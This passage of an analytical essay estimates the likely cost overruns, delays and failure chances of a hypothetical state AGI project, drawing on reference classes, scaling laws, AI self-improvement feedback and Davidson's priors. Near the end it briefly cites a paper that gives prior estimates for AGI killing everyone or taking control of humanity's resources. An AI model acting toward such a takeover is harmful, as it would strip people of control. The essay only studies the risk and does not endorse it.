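
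Hundreds of neuroscientists signed a letter in 2014 protesting the project's narrow aims and its management. A mediation committee largely agreed with them the following year. It criticised the way a small group controlled the project, and found that both its leaders and the European Commission had overstated what it could achieve. New managers then shifted the work towards the shared tools.

The Human Brain Project had a fixed budget and a flexible goal. It cost €0.6 billion against a plan of €1 billion, so its cost overrun is −40%, and its schedule overrun is zero. In a table of cost and schedule overruns, it would look better than the genome project, which did reach its goal. The collider and the fusion machines had fixed specifications, so their problems appeared as higher costs and longer delays. In the computing programmes, the money and time were roughly fixed, and the machines could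 do less than planned. An AGI project could have both kinds of problem, with data centres that overrun and research that ends on schedule without AGI.

### What the success of scaling changes

Supporters of current AI methods have a good reply to these examples. The Fifth Generation project bet on an approach that did not improve much with more computing power. Faster machines drew conclusions sooner, but people still had to write the facts and rules. Current models learn from data, and their developers can measure how much they gain from more computing. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found that a model's error in predicting text falls roughly as:

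error ∝ computing^(−0.05)

Ten times the computing lowers the error by 11%, because 10^(−0.05) is 0.89. The run that Berg and Ho described, with 10,000 times the computing of GPT-4's, would lower it by about 37% if the trend held that far. Later research has revised the exponent, but the pattern has held up well.

This difference is substantial because the failure of hand-written rules in the 1980s is weak evidence about whether learning from data will work. A forecaster shouldn't apply the Fifth Generation's result to an AGI project as though the two used the same method. Regular measurements also help a government notice problems early. The reply makes the genome project a more relevant precedent, since its researchers also had a working process and needed to do far more of it.

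Nobody knows what level of prediction error would correspond to AGI, so forecasters can't use it to determine how much computing AGI needs. Developers also test models on programming, mathematics and other useful work, which is much better evidence than the Fifth Generation project's count of inferences per second. But models could improve on those tests and still lack some abilities that the definition of AGI requires.

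NIF is a warning because it was also a bet on scale. Its designers planned a laser nearly 60 times as powerful as any before it and expected it to achieve ignition soon after it opened. Ignition took another 13 years, and much of the improvement came from better fuel capsules and finer control of the beams. The designers were roughly right about the size of machine they needed, but they badly underestimated how much research would remain once they had it. An AGI project could make the same mistake even if scaling works.

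Some other causes of failure had little to do with the technical method. DARPA struggled to coordinate different kinds of work, the Human Brain Project's leaders promised too much, and Congress stopped paying for the Super Collider. A national AGI project could avoid the Fifth Generation's technical mistake and still fail for any of these reasons.

### Why seven cases do not make a base rate

The Human Genome Project and NIF reached their goals, the Super Collider and the three computing programmes did not, and ITER is undecided. A simple count gives two successes in the six decided cases, or 33%, with a standard 95% interval from about 4% to 78%.

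Small changes in which projects are included or how success is defined can change the rate substantially. Adding the James Webb Space Telescope, which overran enormously but works, raises it to three in seven, or 43%. If success requires meeting the original deadline, only the genome project qualifies, and ITER counts as a failure because it has already missed its dates. The rate among the original seven projects, without the telescope, is then one in seven, or 14%.

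Like the shelved AI models, these cases are far from a random sample. Writers discuss them because they are striking, and in AI the striking examples tend to be failures. Suppose governments had run 100 comparable programmes, 60 of which succeeded. If historians wrote about half of the failures and a tenth of the successes, even a reader who read every account would find 20 failures and six successes, and would put the failure rate at 77% instead of 40%.

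American officials already keep some of the early records that an unselected list would need. The Energy Department's rules for capital projects above $50 million include a formal approval of each baseline. A researcher could take every scientific instrument that passed this stage in a given period, including those the government later cancelled. DARPA's yearly budget requests could provide a similar starting point for computing programmes.

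The researcher would then have to copy each project's goal in its original wording, because managers often revise it later. A record of the instruments built would not be enough, since it would show that NIF's lasers were ready in 2009 but not whether they achieved ignition. Every project would also need the same length of follow-up, because NIF would count as a failure twenty years after its 1995 approval but as a success after thirty. It would help if the people judging the outcomes did not know which answer the forecaster hoped for.

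Such a list would need about 96 projects to estimate a failure rate near 50% to within ten percentage points either way, by the standard formula for a proportion. There may not be 96 state projects that were both large and aimed at an unproven result, in which case the researcher would have to include smaller ones. Including them would make the estimate more precise but less relevant to a programme costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

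## The argument that an AGI project belongs to no existing class

An AGI project partly resembles weapons, spacecraft, data centres, software and big science projects, but a sceptic could reasonably ask whether any list of past projects would help forecast it. There are four grounds for doubt: there is no agreed test of completion, the product might speed up its own development, private firms are already ahead of the state, and prices and capabilities change faster than anyone can write a plan. All four could be true without making the project new, because earlier projects may have had the same features.

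### A goal without an agreed test

Other large research projects have also had vague goals. The Human Brain Project, Japan's Fifth Generation project and DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative all set out to build something that nobody had defined precisely. Even the Human Genome Project's leaders had to decide what counted as a complete sequence.

A vague goal affects which parts of the record a forecaster can use. The three computing programmes roughly kept to their schedules but missed their goals, so a forecaster can learn almost nothing from their schedule overruns and much more from their results.

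The choice of test for AGI can also matter more than any overrun. Suppose a project starts in 2027 and plans to reach AGI in five years. If its system would pass a lenient test in 2029 and a later system would pass a strict one in 2035, the schedule overrun for the same engineering is −60% under the lenient test and +60% under the strict one. This is a good reason to fix the test before forecasting, but it doesn't show that the project belongs to no existing class.

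### A product that speeds up its own development

Engineers use computers to design better computers, so a technology that helps to improve itself is not new. A forecast depends on whether the help is strong enough to make progress accelerate without more people or equipment. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for this.

They start with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing to train a model to a given level of ability. Higher efficiency affects further progress in two ways. Past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find, and more efficient training produces more capable models, which can do some of the research. The strength of each link is an elasticity, meaning the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if:

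(past discoveries → new discoveries) + (efficiency → capability) × (capability → new discoveries) > 1

If the total is 0.6, doubling efficiency lets researchers improve it 2^0.6, or 1.52, times as fast in absolute terms. But efficiency has doubled, so its percentage growth rate falls to 76% of what it was. If the total is 1.2, the percentage growth rate rises by 15% with each doubling.

Industries from farming to semiconductors have totals well below one. Semiconductors are the most relevant case, since chip designers have used the industry's own products for decades and still needed ever more researchers to keep chips improving at the same rate. Past technologies therefore had feedback loops, but the loops were weak.

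For AI, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. By their calculation, progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a factor of 2.4 and 15% to a factor of 4. They conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough", but they think the loops are getting stronger and don't rule out crossing the threshold soon. The 9% comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, and it could easily be wrong by enough to change the conclusion.

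Anthropic has published evidence for a stronger loop. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company found that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. This is AL4 on a scale from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, meaning that Claude did at least large portions of it under close direction. None was at AL5.

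The 26% figure measures Claude's share of the work, not the speed of research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because people have to check what it produces. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code had already become the bottleneck at the company. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that more than 30,000 agents were at work there at any one time, but that number measures effort rather than discoveries.

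Benchmarks have a similar weakness. In CORE-Bench, a test described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a model has to reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly perfect scores fifteen months later. But reproducing a result is easier than finding a new one, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmark scores may not reflect how much research AI has automated in practice.

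The writer Ramez Naam objects in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that results on OpenAI's real research tasks have stayed flat. If he's right, models may be taking over more of the work without improving at the parts that limit progress.

Cunningham and colleagues describe several ways in which that could happen. AI might speed up one part of training until another part limits the whole, so that progress accelerates only temporarily. Some improvements also have a limit. Software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, for example, can at most double its efficiency. Or models could become excellent at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the answer, but improve much more slowly at other jobs. A national project could then speed up its research and still fall short of a goal that covers virtually any cognitive task.

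This evidence doesn't settle how strong the loop will be during a project that hasn't begun. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is insufficient for forecasting automated AI research and warns that an extreme acceleration might be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Of the four arguments, this one has the best claim to identify something new.

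### How the loop would change a schedule forecast

A schedule forecast needs to allow for both the size of the gain from AI self-improvement and the time it takes to arrive. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this with three quantities: how much improvements in AI raise research productivity, how much harder progress becomes as capability advances, and the delay before an improvement increases research capability. That delay includes the whole process of training, testing and deploying a new system.

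Suppose a project's research would take 60 months at its first-year pace, but a new generation of models arrives every 12 months and makes the team 30% faster. The team does 12 months' worth of work in the first year, 15.6 in the second and 20.3 in the third, and finishes after about 41.5 months. If each generation takes 24 months instead, the team finishes after about 51 months. If the remaining problems also become 30% harder with each generation, the gains cancel out and the research takes the full 60 months.

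The loop could also make an overrun larger. If planners count on the faster pace and promise AGI in 41.5 months, but the speed-up doesn't happen and the project takes 60 months, it overruns its schedule by 45%. A forecaster therefore has to check whether the baseline already includes a speed-up before adding an uplift from past projects or an allowance for faster research.

The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90 of its code* reports three futures that Anthropic considers: the trend stalls, AI keeps making people more productive while they stay in charge, or AI takes over its own improvement. A schedule for each future would be more useful than an average of the three, which might not describe any of them. The buildings and power stations would need their own schedule in every case, because faster research doesn't shorten the wait for a turbine.

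### Private firms that are already ahead

States have tried to catch up with private industry before. European governments backed Airbus from 1970, when American companies dominated the market for large airliners, and in 2003 Airbus delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time. The public Human Genome Project started ahead, but in 1998 a private company, Celera, set out to finish first. The public project sped up, and the two announced rough drafts together in June 2000.

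These cases suggest that a forecaster should estimate how far the project trails the leading company, as well as how much work it has to do. If a state laboratory starts two years behind and advances 25% faster than the leading company, it needs eight years to catch up (2 ÷ 0.25). If it advances only 5% faster, it needs 40 years. A forced merger would avoid most of this delay.

A larger class of catch-up programmes, from aircraft to chips, would be worth collecting, and it would need to include the ones that never caught up. The harder problem is that AI may help the leader stay ahead. A company with the best model can use it for research while a government is still building its first, whereas Boeing couldn't use its airliners to design their successors. The eight-year estimate assumes that the relative speeds stay the same, which is doubtful if the leader's research is accelerating.

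### Prices and capabilities that outrun the plan

AI developers need much less computing each year to reach a given level of ability. Most of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected for recent years show a reduction of around threefold a year, and one shows tenfold. From 2019 to 2026, the computing needed to match GPT-2's training performance fell by a factor of about 700, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

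If the computing needed for a given result falls threefold each year, a government that takes 18 months to write and approve a plan will need only about a fifth of the original amount by the time work begins (3^1.5 ≈ 5.2), or about a thirtieth if the annual improvement is tenfold. A budget based on a fixed capability would then be far too large, unless the planners raised their target or chip prices rose.

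Earlier projects also had to plan around fast-changing technology. The genome project's leaders set the goal and let the methods improve, while the Fifth Generation's planners committed to a kind of machine that ordinary computers soon overtook. A plan that specifies the result should therefore last longer than one that specifies the hardware.

Changing prices also make the record of overruns harder to apply to an AGI project. The Oxford figures exclude inflation, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that no standard price index suits AI research, because computing gets cheaper quickly while wages don't. If a project spends $100 billion as planned but computing prices halve, an accountant could report no overrun, because spending matched the plan, or a large real overrun, because the project used far more computing than planned. The forecaster therefore needs to choose a price index as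 well as the baseline.

So each feature has some precedent, although the precedent for self-acceleration is weak. No project has had all four together, but almost any project becomes unique if the list of features is long enough, as happened with John Venn's consumptive Englishman. The combination matters most where the features affect one another, as when a private leader uses its own models to increase its lead.

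### When a comparison is only an analogy

The dispute over whether AI has a reference class goes back to at least 2005, when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in an email discussion that no past situation was similar enough to AI's arrival to permit an outside view. The economist Robin Hanson quoted this argument in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (Hanson, 2005) and replied that a forecaster could look at other occasions when someone predicted an event and claimed that nothing like it had happened before.

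Hanson's suggestion cleverly turns the claim of uniqueness into a reference class, but someone would have to collect the predictions, and the answer would depend on where they looked. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky complained that people could use the same method to produce a class of successful predictions or a class of failed ones, depending on the conclusion they wanted. He took an outside view to mean finding out what happened the last dozen times someone tried "pretty much the same thing".

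He later gave a rule for telling the two apart. If the new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from one another, the comparison is only an analogy. Under this rule, a new motorway clearly belongs with the 2,250 roads in the Oxford table. An AGI project differs too much from those roads, and probably from the members of every class with good cost data.

The evidence for the outside view comes mainly from cases that closely resemble earlier ones. *Inside outside view*, a reference article on the dispute, describes experiments in which people predicted when they would finish their Christmas shopping. One year's shopping resembles the next much more than the invention of the internet resembles the invention of agriculture. When the resemblance is loose, two people can each pick a class that supports their own view and insist that the other's doesn't count, which is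 known as "reference class tennis". *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* recommends reasoning about causes instead.

The rule is useful, but a forecaster still has to decide which differences count. The IT projects in one sample had budgets from $77,000 to $4.5 billion, so the largest was about 58,000 times the smallest. An AGI project costing $100 billion would be only about 22 times the largest. It therefore meets the rule on size, but it fails the rule because nobody knows whether its goal is achievable.

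A diverse class also makes the rule easier to satisfy. If a forecaster pools projects to build bombs, telescopes, payroll systems and dams, they differ so much that an AGI project no longer stands out, but the forecast becomes too broad to set a budget. Applying the rule can expose a false claim of precision, but there may be no class that is both similar to the project and informative.

A poor class may still be the best guide available. *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue on the same question, compares using people's sleep to predict another person's with using it to predict a cat's. One speaker points out that software managers will claim their projects are as different from other software as cats are from humans. The same speaker suggests that someone who has only ever observed people might do best to start from the human figure of eight hours when predicting a cat's sleep. That forecaster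 should allow a much wider margin of error, as should anyone who applies an overrun from space telescopes to AGI.

Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, argued that forecasters should stop using the term "outside view". He had heard people use it for reference classes, extrapolated trends, expert opinion, averages of several methods, corrections for bias, and the feeling that an idea sounds too strange to be true. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. He worried that the good record of reference class forecasting gives people unwarranted confidence in the other methods. He did not object to the methods themselves and only wanted people to name the one they were using.

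One reviewer replied that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a term, and suggested asking speakers what they mean by it. Kokotajlo called this milder version sensible but stood by his own. Either version helps here. Adding the average overrun for buildings to the cost of a data hall uses a reference class. Setting an AGI budget at Apollo's share of GDP is an analogy, and predicting next year's computing from past growth extrapolates a trend. Calling all three an outside view would suggest that they deserve equal confidence.

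### The reply from uniqueness bias

The best evidence against claims of uniqueness comes from IT projects. For *Uniqueness Bias* (2024), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues contacted 365 organisations, 34 of which supplied records of estimated and actual results. The researchers then interviewed the leaders of 219 finished projects and asked how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore difficult to compare with others. Answers ranged from 1 ("not unique at all") to 10 (truly one of a kind), with 4 meaning a few unique aspects and 7 meaning unique to some of the people involved.

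Among the 167 projects with usable cost data, each extra point in a project's rating was associated with a cost overrun about five percentage points higher. Under the paper's formula, a project rated 1 would finish about 6% under budget on average, and one rated 10 about 38% over. That gap is roughly 45 points, but the 95% interval for the slope implies a range of 10 to 78. The paper reports that the risk of an extreme overrun, defined as 76% or more, rose from 1% at the bottom of the scale to 37% at the top, although its printed coefficients give about 30% for the top. Ratings had no significant link with schedule overruns.

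In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues checked whether the leaders were right by comparing the 59 projects (27%) that scored at least 7 with 6,219 others. They found that in every case someone in the same organisation or industry had already done something similar. One leader gave a 10 to installing standard warehouse software in the Czech Republic, although his company already ran it at nearly 1,000 other sites.

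A planner's feeling that an AGI project is unique is very weak evidence that it is. Suppose one project in a thousand is really new and all of those score at least 7 for uniqueness. If 27% of all projects score that high, only about 0.4% of the high scorers are really new (0.001 ÷ 0.27). Sponsors also have a motive to exaggerate a project's novelty, since novelty attracts support and funding.

But the study can't show that an AGI project has a good reference class. Every project in the sample was an IT project, and none of the 59 that the researchers checked was new, so the results have no bearing on how truly new projects turn out. The interviews also took place after the projects had ended, so a leader whose budget had doubled might have called the project unique to explain the overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues admit that their statistics can't rule this out. They argue that the bias probably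 came before the overruns, based on other research and on links between the ratings and features such as unknowns in the design.

They go further and suggest that truly unique projects hardly exist. Part of their evidence is that they asked hundreds of managers for an example, and nobody gave one that the whole group accepted. The closest was the launch of mobile texting, which the group rejected because the telegraph, telephone and fax machine had come before it. By that standard, nothing could be new. A history of the telegraph might help someone predict how texting would spread, but it contains no distribution of costs for a texting project, so it is an analogy under Yudkowsky's rule.

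Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that NASA's leaders disliked hearing the Apollo programme called exceptional, because they believed that earlier flights had supplied the basic knowledge and technology. By the same reasoning, a planner who claims that an AGI project is new should have to say what knowledge is missing, and anyone who denies it should have to name the projects that supplied that knowledge.

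### Splitting the project into comparable parts

When a project as a whole has no close match, Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend breaking it into parts that do. A manager at an international bank found that large programmes looked unique until his teams divided them into tasks. For example, someone planning to move a system to new software could ask people who had done it before.

Several parts of an AGI project, such as data halls, gas turbines, land purchases and staff security checks, have their own track records, and most would qualify under Yudkowsky's rule. By choosing a reference class for each of these parts, a forecaster can limit the claim of uniqueness to the work that has no precedent, and avoid guessing about the whole project because one part is uncertain. Combining the forecasts requires assumptions about how the parts' overruns are correlated.

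Splitting the project into parts helps the forecaster with buildings, chips and power, but it is weakest on the most important part, the research that has to turn computing into AGI. It can also lead the forecaster to overlook the work of making the parts fit together, at which DARPA failed in the 1980s.

Forecasters can treat a part with no records cautiously, as a Swedish official did in 2004. He needed to estimate the cost of dismantling the country's nuclear power stations and storing their waste, which almost nobody had done under normal conditions. Consultants had given him a cost risk lower than that of roads and railways, which made no sense because the nuclear work was slower and less familiar. He used Flyvbjerg's transport data as a minimum, assuming that the true risk would be higher, and planned to raise the payments later if necessary.

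The Oxford table gives a rough check on using transport overruns as a floor for nuclear projects. In the 2023 data, nuclear decommissioning overran by 48% on average, more than roads (16%) or rail (34%), but in the 2026 version it averaged 34%, slightly below rail's 39%. Nuclear storage averaged 238% in the first version and 233% in the second, so a floor based on transport would have been correct but far too low to use as a budget. An AGI project could similarly use the record of difficult software projects as a minimum for the cost risk of its research.

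### Widening the class

The other remedy is to look for a much broader class and accept a vaguer forecast. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used this approach to forecast when anyone would build AGI. He imagined someone who had known since 1956 only how much effort was going into AI and that it had not yet succeeded, and asked what chance that person should give to AGI by the end of 2036.

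Davidson's simplest model treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. An old formula by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace would put the chance for the next year at 1 in 66 after 64 failed years, and the chance by 2036 at 20%. But the formula starts from a 50% chance in the very first year and a 91% chance within ten, which is absurd for an ambitious research goal. Davidson therefore used a more general version:

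E(p) = 1 ÷ (N + n ÷ v)

E(p) is the chance of success in the next year, and n is the number of years that have passed without success. The chance in the first year was 1 ÷ N, so a harder goal has a larger N. The term v controls how quickly failures lower the estimate, and Davidson usually set it to 1.

With his central value of N = 300, the chance for 2021 was 1 ÷ (300 + 64), or 1 in 364. The chance of at least one success in the 16 years to 2036 was:

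1 − (363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379) = 1 − 363/379 ≈ 4%

Davidson used reference classes to choose N. One class consists of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was openly trying to develop, and he listed 11 examples that took a median of 75 years. He favoured values of N between 100 and 1,000 based on four such classes, which give probabilities of AGI by 2036 of about 9% and 1.5% respectively. He considered the arguments from all four classes fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

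He also tried counting trials in units of researchers' work or computing power instead of years. Both were growing quickly, so the coming years would contain more trials, which raised the central estimates to 8% and 15%. After combining the versions and allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible, he settled on about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

Kokotajlo cites Davidson's classes as a proper use of the method, with data behind them. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi informative priors* explains the model in simpler terms. A commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines* objected that the "first trial" has no clear meaning. Davidson's partial answer is that a forecaster can set N by assuming a chance of success over a longer period, such as 10% within the first 20 years. The forecast then hardly changes if a trial lasts a month instead of a year. The objection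 is harder to answer for AGI, because the model needs every year to be a clear success or failure, and people may disagree about which it was.

Since 2021, the formula's estimate has changed much less than the evidence. If 2026 ends without AGI, n rises from 64 to 70 and the yearly chance falls only from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. The chance by 2036 falls to about 2.6%, almost entirely because ten years remain instead of sixteen. According to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and the stock of AI chips has been growing 3.3-fold a year. At that rate the stock doubles about every seven months, so treating each doubling as a trial would give about 17 trials in the next decade instead of 10.

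The formula also leaves out what AI systems can do. Davidson warned that his near-term chances were probably too high because the best systems of 2021 were far from AGI. That warning is much weaker now that Anthropic reports that its model leads a quarter of its research. A forecaster who stayed at 2.6% would ignore most of what has happened since 2021, so the figure is better as a starting point than as a forecast.

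Davidson's method has two further gaps when applied to a national project. It doesn't include costs, so it can't help set a budget. It also counts AGI built by anyone, including a company that builds it before the government does.

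## One hypothetical project forecast from each class and from a mixture

Suppose a government decides to build AGI at an estimated cost of $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, which as a share of American GDP is close to the Manhattan Project's peak. The planners state the estimate in constant prices at the final investment decision, and everyone agrees on the test the finished system must pass. Few real projects would start with such clear terms, but the recorded overruns apply only to estimates made this way.

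### Ten forecasts for one project

The pooled nuclear projects in *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage*, the Swiss study, needed an uplift of 67% at P50, which gives:

$500 billion × 1.67 = $835 billion

The table below does the same for the costs and durations of ten classes, with empty cells where a class has no usable data. The percentiles for dams come from *Should we build more large dams?* (2014), which covers 245 dams. The average delays for solar farms and nuclear power stations come from the *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project*. Tail averages cover only the projects that overran by at least 50%. Percival gives a tail average of 453% for IT, and Friedemann's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy* quotes one of 204% for nuclear power from Flyvbjerg and Gardner's book.

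| Reference class | Cost | Duration | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar farms | Mean $505 billion | Mean 4.0 years | |
| Data centres | | Two sites: 4.4 to 5.2 years | |
| Large dams | P50 $630 billion; P80 $995 billion; mean $980 billion | P50 5.1 years; P80 6.6 years | |
| Nuclear projects | P50 $835 billion; P80 $1.51 trillion; mean $1.1 trillion; tail average $1.52 trillion | P50 5.6 years; P80 8.2 years; mean 6.6 years | |
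| IT systems | P50 $500 billion or less; P80 just under $750 billion; mean $865 billion; tail average $2.8 trillion | Mean 5.0 years | |
| Defence | Mean $745 billion | | |
| Space projects | P50 $675 billion; P80 about $900 billion; mean $780 billion | | 11% (cancellation only) |
| Wartime weapons | One project: $2.25 trillion | One project: 4.2 years | 50% (3 of 6) |
| Frontier AI models | | One model: 6.0 years | |
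| Big science and state computing | | | 67% (4 of 6) |

The cost forecast depends on the statistic as well as the class, and the largest is about five and a half times the smallest. The wartime class is the only one with an entry in every column, but its cost and duration come from the Manhattan Project alone. The National Academies' *Findings and Recommendations from Primary References* lists a finding that schedule slips in space projects are "nearly universal", which gives the direction of the forecasting error but not its size.

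The failure figures are the least reliable in the table. The 11% assumes that NASA's cancellation rate from a single year, when it cancelled one of its 36 major projects, holds for four years (1 − (35/36)⁴). It also leaves out projects that finish without reaching their goal. The other two figures are based on six cases each. Davidson's formula for a goal that nobody has yet reached would put the chance of AGI within four years at about 1%, and so the chance of failure at 99%, but it ignores what AI systems can already do.

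### Which figure answers which question

Within one class, a mean, a percentile and a tail average can be far apart or misleadingly close. For dams, the mean is $980 billion, which is nearly the same as the P80 and $350 billion above the P50. The worst dam in the Muskrat Falls data overran by 5,142%, which alone raises the average overrun of the 269 dams by 19 percentage points.

For nuclear projects, the P80 is $1.51 trillion and the tail average is almost the same, at $1.52 trillion. One project in five costs more than the P80. The tail average is the average cost if the project overruns by half or more, as 55% of nuclear power stations do. Only 18% of IT projects overrun by that much, so using the IT tail average of $2.8 trillion as "the IT forecast" would treat a bad outcome as the normal one. IT delays also look worse in the tail. Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that the worst sixth of their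 IT projects ran almost 70% late on average, which would turn four years into about 6.8.

*Here There Be Dragons* (2020) compares four distributions that have the same 70th percentile but very different tails. A government that budgeted at that percentile would set aside the same amount under all four, even though the risks beyond it differ greatly.

The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* recommends the mean for judging whether a project in a large portfolio is worth its cost, and a high percentile for judging whether the funder can afford it. Decision makers on High Speed 2, a British railway, asked for P95. The report also suggests splitting the contingency, so that the project manager controls the money up to P50 and the funder holds the rest up to P80. With the nuclear class, the AGI project's manager would have $835 billion to spend and the government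 would keep another $675 billion in reserve.

All these figures exclude inflation, so a treasury would need more cash than the amounts given. For dams, including unexpected inflation raises the P80 uplift from 99% to 176%, which would take the budget from $995 billion to $1.38 trillion. However, many of those dams were in countries with severe inflation.

A project with one of the largest overruns may also no longer be the project that the government approved. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* observes that a project far over budget has almost always changed its design. If the AGI project cost $2.8 trillion, much of the money would probably have gone to training runs and data centres that were not in the original plan.

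### Mixing classes

A forecaster may be unsure which class the whole project belongs to. Suppose she thinks it equally likely to behave like an IT system or a nuclear power station. She should then mix the two distributions, which for the chance of an overrun of 50% or more means:

(0.5 × 18%) + (0.5 × 55%) = 36.5%

Means mix in the same way. The averages of 73% and 120% give 96.5%, or a cost of about $983 billion.

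The P80 of the mixture is the cost that 20% of the mixed distribution exceeds, which generally differs from the average of the two classes' P80s. A Pareto curve with a parameter of 1.3 describes most of the IT tail, and a lognormal curve through the Swiss P50 and P80 fits the upper half of the nuclear data well. On those curves, about 10% of IT projects and 30% of nuclear projects would cost more than $1.2 trillion. The average of those two shares is 20%, so the mixture's P80 is about $1.2 trillion. Averaging the two P80s would have given $1.13 trillion.

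The error is small in this example, but it can be large when the two classes have very different costs. If every project in one class cost $500 billion and every project in the other cost $1.5 trillion, averaging their medians would give a forecast of $1 trillion, even though no project in either class cost that amount.

The project might also belong to none of the classes. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) says that reference class forecasting does not apply when the designs are radically different. A forecaster can allow for this possibility by leaving some of the weight unassigned. With 40% on IT, 40% on nuclear power and 20% on "none of these", the known classes contribute 29.2 percentage points to the chance of an overrun of 50% or more. The unassigned part could add between 0 and 20 points, so the forecast becomes a range from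 29% to 49%. This range is less convenient than the 36.5% from an even split between IT and nuclear power, but it does not assume that the project resembles either.

### Adding the parts

If the forecaster instead thinks that the chips behave like one class and the research like another, she should forecast each part separately and add the costs. Dams provide some evidence for splitting projects this way. *Should we build more large dams?* found that schedule overruns increased with the length of the dam wall and decreased with generating capacity. It suggests that this is because builders have to fit a wall to its site, whereas turbines come from a factory.

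Suppose the AGI project's budget is $270 billion for computing hardware, $130 billion for buildings and power, and $100 billion for research. If the hardware overruns like a solar farm (1%), the construction like an average building (52%) and the research like an average IT project (73%), the expected total is:

(270 × 1.01) + (130 × 1.52) + (100 × 1.73) ≈ $643 billion

Mixing the same three classes, with weights of 54%, 26% and 20% to match their shares of the budget, gives exactly the same mean as adding separate forecasts. But when adding is the right method, mixing exaggerates the largest possible overruns. If the research overran by as much as the average IT project in the tail, it would cost $553 billion, and the total would be $953 billion with everything else on budget. In the mixture, the same percentage overrun applies to all $500 billion and produces the $2.8 trillion bill.

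She can also do both. If she isn't sure whether the research will behave like an IT project or a nuclear power project, she can mix those two classes for the research alone. This raises the research's expected cost to $197 billion and the total to $667 billion.

Adding percentiles is harder because the result depends on whether the parts' costs are correlated. Suppose two parts each have an 80% chance of costing $100 billion and a 20% chance of costing $300 billion. The P80 of each is $100 billion. If they are independent, the total has only a 64% chance of staying within $200 billion, and its P80 is $400 billion. If one part costs $300 billion whenever the other does, the P80 of the total falls to $200 billion, but the chance of a $600 billion total rises from 4% to 20%.

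Problems tended to occur together in past projects. In the Muskrat Falls data, 10% of dams had an extreme cost overrun and 6% an extreme delay. If the two were independent, about 0.6% of dams would have had both, but 2% did. Cato Institute's *Megaprojects*, an essay by Flyvbjerg, treats outcomes as independent. It multiplies one-in-ten chances of meeting the budget, the schedule and the promised benefits, and concludes that one project in a thousand achieves all three. In the larger database that Friedemann describes, the share is 0.5%, five times as high. The databases contain different projects, so links between the outcomes may explain only part of the gap.

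A delay in one part can also raise the cost of another. Suppose the AGI project's power supply is a year late and everything else is ready. The research team costs $25 billion a year whether or not it has computers. If the chips last five years, the idle year uses up a fifth of their working life, worth $54 billion. The total is $79 billion, or 16% of the original budget, even though the chips and the researchers each cost what the planners expected. The separate overruns for hardware and research would not include this amount, so the forecaster has to add it, along with the extra year.

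The timing of a delay also matters. To help plan High Speed 2, Flyvbjerg's team examined the high-speed railways with the worst overruns. According to Friedemann, they found that ordinary risks had compounded one another on projects already under strain, and that early delays set off chain reactions because so much work remained. A late turbine contract in the AGI project's first year could therefore do more damage than an equally long delay in its last.

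Splitting the project tempts planners to forecast each part from their own knowledge of it, which brings back the inside view. Inside-view forecasts can be far too optimistic, as they were for the Niagara Tunnel in Canada. Its owner ran a risk analysis and set aside enough contingency to be 90% certain of meeting the targets for the tunnelling contract. The planners expected the boring machine to advance 14.55 metres a day, but it advanced only 6.06. The tunnel opened 42 months late and cost about CAD 1.5 billion instead of CAD 985 million.

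### How the pooling rule changes a probability

Forecasters who agree on the classes and the weights can still get different answers if they average differently. A geometric mean gives very small figures much more influence than an arithmetic mean does. If two equally weighted classes give probabilities of 10% and 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean is 0.1%.

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) gives priors for the risk that superhuman AGI would kill everyone or take control of humanity's resources. One of its reference classes compares AGI with newly intelligent species, such as humans, and records the share of earlier species' resources that they captured. The estimates range from less than a billionth to 50%. Their weighted arithmetic mean is 5.99%, about 425 times their weighted geometric mean of 0.0141%. Both means are shares of resources,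 not probabilities of an AI takeover.

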